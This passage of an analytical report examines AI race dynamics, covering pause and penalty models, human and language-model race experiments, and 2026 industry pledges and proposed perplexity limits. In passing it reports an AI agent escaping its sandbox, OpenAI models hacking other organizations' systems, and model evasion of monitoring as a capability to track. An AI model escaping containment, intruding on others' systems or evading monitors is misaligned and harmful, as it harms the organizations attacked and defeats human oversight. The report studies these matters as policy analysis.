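| Races, but raises safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute | 57 percent | 99 percent |
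| Limits capability research to 5 percent of compute and gives safety 25 percent | 41 percent | 86 percent |
| Limits capability research to 2.5 percent, with no extra safety research | 57 percent | 83 percent |
| Slows down whenever the monthly hazard would pass a ceiling | 97 percent | 99 percent |
| Uses only older models in its research | 87 percent | 97 percent |

In the middle column, a year's pause with safety research does the most good, and the leader keeps first place. The follower draws level just as the leader restarts, but at equal capability the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's speed, so the leader pulls away again. A country that believed these numbers could pause alone and still expect to win. But it would have no lead left when it restarted, and a stronger follower would overtake it before the year ended.

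Some limits raise global risk when another country is racing. If no other country were racing, a ceiling on monthly hazard would lower the leader's risk from 75 to 65 percent, and making researchers use older models would lower it to 68 percent. With a follower racing, the ceiling raises global risk from 80 to 97 percent, and the older-model rule raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff period, when its models are already very capable. This gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level with less safety knowledge. Under the ceiling, the chance that the follower causes the catastrophe rises from 13 to 47 percent.

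Moving very slowly has a similar problem. The best common rule for domestic labs in Gan's earlier study was to spend 0.06 percent of compute on capability research, which would let the follower overtake after about 14 months. A share of 0.85 percent is just enough to keep the lead, but global risk is then 72 percent, with 59 points coming from the follower. Raising the share to 2.5 percent lowers the total to 57 percent. A government that counts only the risk from its own companies would therefore choose the wrong speed.

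If the takeoff period lasts 18 months, the leader does best to pause at the start. If it lasts 36 months, the leader does best to begin its pause almost 15 months in, which leaves a risk of 49 percent. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's advice to save the delay for later, but only in the slower scenario.

The other results may not hold if finishing first doesn't stop the other country's programme. In that case, shown in the last column, a year's pause by the leader lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. Most of the remaining danger comes from the follower, whose safety research Gan assumes to be half as productive as the leader's. If the follower also adopted half of the leader's safety findings, the risk after the pause would be 47 percent. A country that slows down alone therefore has good reason to publish its safety findings, even if it keeps its other research secret.

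### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons for four years, from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's in August 1949. That lead was eight times as long as the one in Gan's model, yet the Americans got surprisingly little from it. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet forces began to blockade West Berlin that June.

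One reason is that the United States had few bombs at first, with about 9 in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948, while the Soviet army remained very strong in Europe. The monopoly also ended before 1953, which American intelligence had considered the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union caught up largely through what Gan calls diffusion, since its first bomb copied an American design with help from spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

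This is evidence against the third step, from a technical lead to domination, but it is a single case. American leaders could have threatened or attacked the Soviet Union and chose not to, and another government might choose differently. The monopoly also had some value, since it reassured Western Europe while American ground forces were going home. The analogy is weakest on production, because a bomb can't help anyone build more bombs, while advanced AI might design factories and help run them. That would shorten the delay between having a technology and having enough of it.

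A country with a large arsenal of AI-designed weapons would still face rivals with nuclear weapons, which the United States didn't in 1945. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a disarming strike would be extremely complex and that no country could rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. The attacker would need great confidence that all of these measures would fail, since a few surviving warheads could destroy its cities. The main danger Fearon sees is that AGI could help small groups build weapons of mass destruction, which would threaten the winner of the race as well as the loser.

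### Inventing a technology and using it

AI could give one country a decisive lead without any attack, by making it so much richer that others had to accept its terms. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that inventing a technology first gives a country such a lead. His *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, through their whole economies. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States moved ahead economically by using machine tools in many industries and training large numbers of engineers. A century later, Japan excelled at making electronics, while American firms made wider use of computers.

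If AI follows this pattern, a six-month lead in invention matters little, because adoption takes decades and depends on skills that a country can build without being first. The Chinese government's emphasis on adoption fits Ding's theory better than it fits a race to AGI. But Ding's cases all involve technologies that people had to learn to use. An AI that could do a whole job without help might spread much faster, and the country that had it first could put millions of copies to work as soon as it had the chips. The historical evidence applies best to AI that still needs skilled users, like the systems Epoch AI tested.

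Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo (2025) recommend that Europe come second on purpose. They would let American and Chinese companies pay for the most advanced models, while Europe concentrates on applying AI and keeps the freedom to change suppliers. The RAND model leaves out the cost of being first. Suppose that second place is worth 80 because copying is easy, and that the winner must spend 20 more than the follower. A first place worth 100 then has no net advantage, and even a small shared risk makes racing a mistake.

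Coming second is a workable strategy only if somebody is willing to supply the country with advanced models. A leader trying to turn a lead of a few months into a decisive advantage would not export its best models, so a second mover is safest when several countries or companies can supply nearly the same thing. Europe could have that choice of suppliers through close competition between American and Chinese developers, or through open models. It couldn't count on having it if one country were far ahead of the rest, which is the situation that people who favour racing have in mind.

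## How competitors behave in experiments and in practice

The models predict that competitors will often race even when they would all do better by going slowly, and that enough danger can change their behaviour. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction in games played for small sums of money. Evidence from practice includes several public promises about safety and speed that AI companies and their leaders made in 2026.

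### People in a two-player race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. Each round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

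Players also earned points each round: 1 each if both were safe, 2 each if both were unsafe, and, if only one was unsafe, 2.4 for that player and 0.6 for the other. At the end, a winner who had been unsafe in every round faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk. Losers kept their round earnings whatever they had done.

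The table gives a player's expected points in a race of nine rounds, the expected length, if each player makes the same choice throughout.

| | Maximum risk of 10 percent | 60 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At 10 percent, unsafe development is best for each player and for the pair, so there is no dilemma. At 60 and 90 percent, the game is a stag hunt. But players can switch between rounds, and one unsafe round is enough to beat a rival who is always safe. Even in the 90 percent group, that round carries only a 10 percent risk and raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 99. This makes mutual safety harder to sustain than it appears from the table.

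Of 471 recruits, 340 finished the experiment. After the first round, players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent in the 60 and 90 percent groups. At that rate, a winner in the 90 percent group had about an even chance of losing everything. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. Players' willingness to gamble, measured before the race, didn't predict their choices.

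The drop from 64 to 56 percent is weak evidence that danger makes people more careful. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how the other two had behaved, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the others. Once the analysis controlled for nationality and other traits, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Frequent unsafe play at high risk is still consistent with the models, because a stag hunt also has an equilibrium in which everyone races.

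The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. The odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen it. This fits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' expectation that one firm's credible restraint leads others to slow down, and it suggests that one firm's haste can also lead others to speed up. But each choice depended on everything that had happened in the race, so the experiment can't show that the rival's last move caused the response.

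The finding in the paper's title is less secure. When both players had chosen the safe option on their previous move, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to the unsafe one, which is consistent with Roussel and colleagues' model of a frontrunner and a laggard. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It disappeared in a simpler version that didn't separate players by their previous moves.

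### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models each play the game against a copy of itself. The table compares the models' choices in the first five rounds with those of the human players.

| Player | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 percent |
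| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 percent |
| People | 56 percent |
| Three Gemini models | 73 to 83 percent |

Similar averages can come from different behaviour. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10 percent and in almost none when it was 90 percent. In both cases it made the choice that earns the pair more points. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 12 to 15 percent of the time whatever the risk. People varied much more than any one model. When the researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns, the human players showed all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

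When the prompt described the company's executive as very fond of risk instead of very cautious, a model's share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models respond to a prompt than of how AI companies behave. The models may also have misunderstood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time.

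The experiments also included races with more than two players. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither shows the steady increase in racing that Gan's model predicts as more labs compete. But the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players, so these results don't isolate the effect of adding competitors.

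The most important thing both experiments leave out is a catastrophe that hurts everyone. A rival's accident can't harm a careful player in this game, but in most models of AGI a lab that does everything right can still lose everything because another lab was careless. Adding that danger could make people less careful, because their own caution would protect them less, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. It would also give them more to gain from an agreement, but players in the experiments had no way to talk to each other, sign an agreement or impose a penalty. The experiments show that people often take large risks to win a small prize and tend to match a rival's risk-taking, but not whether they would hold back to prevent a disaster for everyone.

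### What companies and governments promised in 2026

Five public steps during 2026 concerned the pace or safety of AI development.

| Step | What it promised or changed | Limit on speed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy change, February | Dropped the company's commitments to pause on its own | Removed a conditional limit | None |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July | Asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing | None | None |
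| Statements by AI leaders, September | Supported slower development | None that bound a company | None |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Safety controls, audits and board oversight | None | None |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | None | None reported |

From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. This limited its speed only under certain conditions, and the company itself judged whether they had arisen. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports that critics organized by the Center for AI Safety cited this decision against the company. Anthropic could change the policy without penalty because it had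 made the promise only to itself and the public.

Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the July letter, which asked government for an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. An employee's signature doesn't bind the employer, so the letter is better evidence of researchers' opinions than of what their companies will do.

In September, Amodei called for pacing, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported the call. All four can set a company's speed, but their statements didn't commit any company to a particular pace. Anthropic's six-week training delay slowed one project, but the company chose it alone and no rival had to match it.

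The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which President Trump called "morally binding" and compared to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Each company promised four layers of oversight: internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator to examine them, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

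The government did not present the Accord as a way to slow down. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump also backed building more data centres (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026).

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the call set no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

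### Why audits alone would not slow the race

Gan applies the model of three racing labs to the Accord. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the value of that month exceeds the 8.3 percent hurdle. An audit doesn't change the hurdle, because it doesn't change the number of labs, the prize, or how much arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning it. Signing the Accord therefore leaves each lab's reward for speed unchanged. Even if the four layers became law, which the Accord mentions as a possibility, each lab would still be free to choose its pace.

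The Accord could still lower the risk by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raised the share of its compute spent on safety from 5 to 10 percent, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 68 percent. At the 25 percent share discussed earlier, it would fall to 54 percent.

Audits might also make safety research more productive, for example by showing a lab which of its methods fail. The table shows what would happen in Gan's model. In the first risk column, labs keep half their compute in capability research, and in the last they can change that share.

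| Productivity of safety research | Risk at the old speed | Research share labs then choose | Risk at the new speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent |
| 25 percent higher | 63 percent | 61 percent | 66 percent |
| 50 percent higher | 51 percent | 78 percent | 59 percent |
| Twice as high | 32 percent | 95 percent | 44 percent |

When models are safer, an extra month of delay removes less danger, so labs speed up. The faster race cancels between a quarter and a third of the safety improvement, but the remaining gain is still large. A common rule that delayed every lab by up to a year left the risk at 47 percent, and doubling the productivity of safety research would do slightly more good than that rule. However, nobody has shown that audits could double that productivity.

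In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Their firms can avoid all danger by staying within what safety research has covered, whereas in Gan's model safety research reduces the danger but never removes it. Audits could encourage companies to wait if they helped establish that a given level of capability was safe, but if they only made each model somewhat less dangerous, companies would be more likely to use the improvement to go faster.

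Gan's prediction also leaves out the judgement of the people doing the oversight. Labs in the model choose one research share and keep it throughout the takeoff period, whereas a real board committee could read an alarming audit and postpone an AI model. The Accord permits such a delay but doesn't require it. If a committee ordered a long one, its company would bear the full commercial loss while rivals continued.

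### Failed restraint, cheap talk or a first step

Anthropic had the most specific promise to stop, and it withdrew that promise while competition was increasing. Gan's model would lead us to expect this, since a lab that slows down alone loses more than it gains. Anthropic later delayed a training run without any promise requiring it, which is also consistent with the model, because a racing lab loses very little from a small delay. The evidence comes from a single company, and the withdrawal is better evidence that companies won't commit to an open-ended pause than that they will never slow down voluntarily.

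A more cynical interpretation is that the September statements were what game theorists call cheap talk, messages that are easy to send and bind nobody. On the day of the Accord, OpenAI announced many new products. Basu also cites reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding, and that its leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before OpenAI models hacked into other organizations' systems. Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the delay need not slow development if the company can raise that much money privately.

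Nonbinding promises, or cheap talk, can sometimes help. In the earlier stag hunt, with a shared cost of 20, a country that promises restraint and is believed gets 70 by keeping its word and 62 by breaking it. In the prisoner's dilemma, with a cost of 5, it does better by breaking its promise and taking 77. But even in the stag hunt, the rival learns little from the promise about what the country intends. A country that plans to race gets 62 if its rival holds back and 50 if its rival races, so it also wants the rival to believe it will hold back. Rivals need some other reason to trust the promise, such as an action that lowers the country's own payoff or the ability to see what the other side is doing. The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment saw each other's choices after every round, whereas AI companies mostly see each other's announcements and released models.

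These could be early steps toward a binding rule. Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start", and its text leaves room for later "laws or regulations". Regular meetings could help the companies agree on standards, and audits could eventually give rivals the information they need to trust one another. In November, OpenAI's leaders went further and proposed agreed limits on capability. But David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated the Accord as an accomplishment in itself, and the Accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. Talks about speed also carry legal risk. In September, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued four companies over an alleged agreement to slow down.

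The February decision best fits the description of failed restraint, and the September statements can fairly be called cheap talk until a company gives up something substantial to honour them. The Accord is harder to classify because its value depends on what follows. If it was a first step, later agreements should limit speed and let competitors check one another's progress. The Paris Call came six weeks later. Its shared alerts about serious incidents would give competitors some information, but signatories could still develop as fast as they liked.

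## Rules and penalties that could hold companies to a slower pace

AI companies attached no known penalty to the promises they made in 2026, so speeding up would have cost them little besides reputation. A penalty deters defection when its expected cost is at least as large as the gain. If d is the chance that a regulator detects a defection, L is what the defector then loses, and G is what it gains by defecting, restraint holds when

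d × L ≥ G.

In the RAND example with a shared cost of 5, racing alone yields 77 and mutual restraint yields 70, so the gain from defecting, G, is 7. If the regulator detects 30 percent of defections, a company that is caught has to lose at least 7/0.3, or about 23, to cancel out that gain on average.

A loss of 23 deters only a company that expects its rival to comply. If the rival is racing, a company gains 12 more by racing too than by holding back, so the loss has to reach 40 to deter it. Between 23 and 40, the penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and a company may still race just because it suspects its rival will. Above 40, holding back is the best choice whatever the rival does.

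A larger first-mover advantage raises the required penalty, because the gain from defecting is (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The table shows the smallest loss that protects mutual restraint when x is 0.3 and c is 5.

| Gap between first and second place | Gain from defecting | 10 percent detection | 30 percent | 60 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7 | 70 | 23 | 12 | 8 |
| 120 | 19 | 190 | 63 | 32 | 21 |
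| 200 | 35 | 350 | 117 | 58 | 39 |

Doubling the gap from 60 to 120 makes the required loss 2.7 times as large, because the shared cost stays the same and offsets a smaller share of the gain. The bottom row matches the breakout scenario, where first place is worth 100 and second place −100. With a 30 percent chance of detection, the loss would have to exceed the value of winning. A regulator can't take more than a company has, so once the required loss exceeds that amount, only better detection will help.

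In Gan's example with three labs, a lab that races while the other two follow the common rule expects a payoff of 224, compared with 158 if it complies. If the chance of being caught is 30 percent, the penalty would have to be 220 to cancel that gain of 66, and 220 is nearly everything the lab expects to get from racing. The regulator also has to act before the race ends, since a company that already has AGI may be too powerful to fine.

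### When regulation costs more than it gains

Companies don't always calculate their best strategy, and may copy whoever is doing well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models an AI race using evolutionary game theory, which studies this kind of imitation. Reaching the prize B takes W rounds of work. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost c and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed s. The faster developer wins the prize, and developers with the same speed split it. Developers also earn a smaller benefit b from their products in each round. An unsafe developer has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out all its gains. Its neglect of safety may also be discovered in any round, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

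Suppose the prize is 10,000 and takes 100 rounds of safe work, and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast but run a 60 percent risk of disaster. Ignoring the small benefits along the way, two safe developers earn 50 each per round. An unsafe developer racing a safe one would earn 150 per round, because it wins the whole prize in two-thirds as many rounds, but the risk of disaster reduces its expected earnings to 60. Two unsafe developers expect 30 each, and a safe developer that loses to an unsafe one gets nothing, so the developers face a prisoner's dilemma.

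Han and colleagues find three zones when the prize is this close.

| Zone | Risk of disaster | At s = 1.5 | Better for the developers | What imitation leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | above 1 − 1/(3s) | above 78 percent | Safe | Safe |
| Dilemma | between the two limits | 33 to 78 percent | Safe | Unsafe |
| Innovation | below 1 − 1/s | below 33 percent | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Enforcing a safety rule helps only in the dilemma zone. In the compliance zone developers are already careful, and in the innovation zone they would earn less under the rule. At a 20 percent risk, for example, two unsafe developers each expect to earn 60 per round, and the rule would cut this to 50.

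These limits are too permissive for a technology that could harm everyone. If unsafe developers were three times as fast, the innovation zone would extend to a 67 percent risk of disaster. Han and colleagues get this result because they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, and a developer can lose no more than its winnings. They report similar results when the racers share the setback, but counting the public's losses would justify regulation at a much lower risk.

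In the model, exposure is also a weak deterrent when the prize is near. With b = 4 and c = 1, the values Han and colleagues use, the lone unsafe developer in the example expects about 61 per round if it is never exposed and 60 if it is always exposed, compared with 51 under mutual safety. An exposed developer loses its product sales but not the prize, so a regulator would have to put the prize itself at risk, for instance by stopping the training of the next AI model.

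Detecting unsafe development matters much more when the prize is remote and developers depend on income from their current products. In a race of a million rounds with a 10 percent risk of disaster, developers who run no risk of being caught choose unsafe development and earn 1.8 each per round. If half of all unsafe rounds are detected, imitation leads developers to choose safe development, but they earn only 1 each per round. Enforcement works in this case, but it lowers their income by 44 percent because the danger it removes was small.

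*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers who punish unsafe rivals themselves, for instance by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work with them. Punishment slows both the rival and the developer that imposes it. If it stops both completely, safe behaviour can spread through the whole dilemma zone, because an unsafe developer that meets a punisher never reaches the prize. Copying a rival's last move, which often sustains cooperation in repeated games, doesn't help in a short race. Punishment can also hold back useful innovation where risk-taking would have been better.

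Rewards avoid this problem in several of the scenarios that Han and colleagues study. Safe developers share knowledge or staff with one another, which lets them move faster while staying safe. But this only works if safe development is harmless at any speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger arises when capability gets ahead of safety research, so a reward that sped up capability growth could undo some of the restraint it was meant to encourage.

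A regulator might not have to watch every developer if a few of them compete with many of the others. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates up to about a thousand developers that compete only with their neighbours in a network. Unsafe development becomes much rarer when a few developers have many connections and most have few, and the researchers suggest that regulators could influence the whole population through that well-connected minority. When every developer has the same number of neighbours, the network makes almost no difference. The handful of companies at the AI frontier are closer to this case, because they all compete with one another.

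### Changing the payoffs without catching anyone

A rule that narrows the gap between first and second place lowers the gain from defecting, so it depends less on detecting violations. In the RAND example, racing against a restrained rival is no longer advantageous once the gap falls from 60 to 25. The winner could close the gap that far by transferring 17.5 to the loser. Enforcing the transfer requires knowing who won, which is much easier than knowing who secretly sped up.

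The windfall clause works in a similar way, except that the winner gives its profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues calculate when companies would want to sign. With two teams, μ = 2 and an enmity of 0.5, pledging the entire prize makes both better off if they value the donations at least 60 percent as much as their own profits. This condition is easier to meet when the race is more dangerous, because the companies could expect less from racing. If enmity is 1, the minimum under their formula is 29 percent with two teams and 7 percent with five.

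A leader can gain from signing even after everyone knows who is ahead. Suppose the leader in the earlier case, whose AI has only a 20 percent chance of being safe, values donations half as much as profits. If it pledges 89 percent of the prize, the pressure to race falls enough that full safety becomes its best choice. Its expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.56, and its rivals' from zero to 0.44. Companies therefore have good reason to sign, but the winner still has to pay once it no longer needs its rivals' cooperation.

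Governments could also put a price on the danger. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges people for the harm they do to others. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a voluntary version. An intermediary arranges for labs to share computing power, data and compatible designs, which makes the labs more valuable but brings AGI closer. It charges for the extra expected damage and spends the money on alignment research. The fee for each deal is

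[2(k − 1)/μ] × λe^(−λτ) × D.

Here k is the factor by which sharing raises the labs' value, and μ is the rate at which that value grows anyway, so the first term is how much sooner the labs deploy under the deal. λ is the speed of safety learning, τ is the time spent on safety before deployment, and D is the damage from a catastrophe.

Suppose sharing adds 5 percent to the value of two labs worth 100 each, μ is 50 percent a year, λ is 20 percent a year, τ is five years and D is 900. The deal brings deployment forward by about ten weeks and lowers the chance of a safe outcome by 1.5 percentage points. The fee is about 13, but the labs gain only 10, so they won't make the deal. A more productive partnership doesn't solve this, because a higher k raises the fee and the gain in the same proportion. With these numbers, labs take part only if a catastrophe would cost less than 6.8 times the value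 of one lab.

Kapelko expects large labs to gain far more than any reasonable fee. That is plausible if the fee reflects only the risk of ordinary accidents, but a fee that reflected the risk of human extinction would leave the intermediary with no customers and no money for research. The fee also covers only the speed that the deals add, so it does not slow the labs' existing pace. Kapelko adds that the plan could fail because the research it funds might itself improve capabilities, in which case arranging more deals would stop helping beyond a certain point.

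Changing the price of computing power is a less precise way for a government to influence developers. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. For evenly matched developers, more expensive compute increases safety only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. A sufficiently large subsidy to a single developer can make the risk as low as the government likes. With a smaller subsidy, supporting a developer that is much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually helps, but supporting one that is only slightly more concerned often makes the race more dangerous. A government therefore needs to know a lot about the companies before choosing which one to support.

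Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason not to go first. In the earlier preemption example, where the leader's AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, deploying first was worth 70 more than following. That advantage disappears if the leader also owes at least 350 when the catastrophe happens, since 20 percent of 350 is 70. But nobody could collect that money after a disaster that destroyed every competitor. Liability can deter such a disaster only if the company pays in advance, perhaps through compulsory insurance with a premium of 70. To set that premium, an insurer would need a credible estimate of the risk.

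### What a limit would measure

A penalty also requires a clear way to tell when a company has broken the rule. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests that labs agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and lower perplexity usually means a more capable model. Labs would stop at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

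Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and would let labs pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They argue that shared rules would protect cautious labs from being left behind. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted training and tests of its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of its sandbox, and that the company said this had "a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman don't propose a first limit, an organization to check compliance or a penalty, so their proposal has no values yet for d or L.

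Setting the limit would be urgent, because perplexity is falling quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures that OpenAI published for 13 models and found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the logarithm is between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI would have taken eleven months to cross that range at the old rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the new one. A lab could therefore go well past the intended limit because of a small measurement error.

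Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but raised three objections to using perplexity as a limit, including that it covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards the model for solving problems. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining result, but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would stop the weaker model first.

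Kaplan also expects labs to manipulate perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A lab could train its model to predict text less well without making it less capable, at almost no cost. Even a very large penalty would then fail to deter the lab, because a regulator that relied on perplexity would not detect a violation.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. The limit could therefore make AI more dangerous even if every lab obeyed it. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warns that labs could use the waiting time to find better training methods, much as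 they could accumulate chips during a pause.

Comparing labs is difficult too. The LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two equally good models have a log-perplexity of 1 per word. If one lab uses 1.25 tokens per word and the other 1.5, their log-perplexities per token are 0.80 and 0.67, and only the second lab has fallen below a limit of 0.7. Measuring per character on the same text would fix this, but OpenAI's published figures come from its own code, so the labs would first have to agree on a test that none of them had trained on.

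Alongside perplexity, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would reveal whether a lab had shifted its effort to reinforcement learning. But companies would also have more results to dispute, and the last two are harder to measure than perplexity. A workable rule would probably use perplexity as an early warning and base penalties on outside evaluators' tests of the finished model.

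### Whether companies may agree to slow down

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict supply, because customers then pay more or get less. An agreement to develop AI more slowly can look much the same to customers, whatever its purpose. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

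Legal risk reduces the payoff from holding back. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 5, each competitor gains only 5 if both hold back rather than race. A 10 percent chance of paying damages of 60 would cost each competitor 6 on average, so they would do better to race.

Amodei wants a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could reassure companies that they may share test results and warnings, but it would help much less with a joint decision to delay new models. A common rule on speed requires such a decision, which Andreessen and other critics fear the leading companies would abuse.

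A limit set by law largely avoids the problem, because companies can obey it without agreeing on anything among themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most ambitious proposal of this kind, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026) objects that the bill would cover systems already in use. Such a broad definition would leave companies little room to evade the law, but it would also ban much more than is necessary to slow development.

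The bill has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Sanders again demanded a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026). Either ban could apply to every American developer at once, including those that would never sign a voluntary agreement, but Congress can't impose the same limit on developers in China.

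## Verification and deterrence between countries

A government can fine a company that breaks a limit on the speed of AI development, or stop its next training run. No court can do that to the United States or China, so each country has to punish the other's violations itself. The most obvious punishment is to resume racing, but that threat deters cheating only if the country can act on it before the cheater has a decisive lead. The response window is the time the country has to detect a secret advance and respond to it.

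In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates how much monitoring two countries would need during a pause in capability research and whether they would pay for it.

### How much monitoring an agreement needs

The game gives each country one of four payoffs, before the cost of monitoring.

| Position of the country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't answer in time | 3.2 |
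| Both comply with the pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances | 0.6 |

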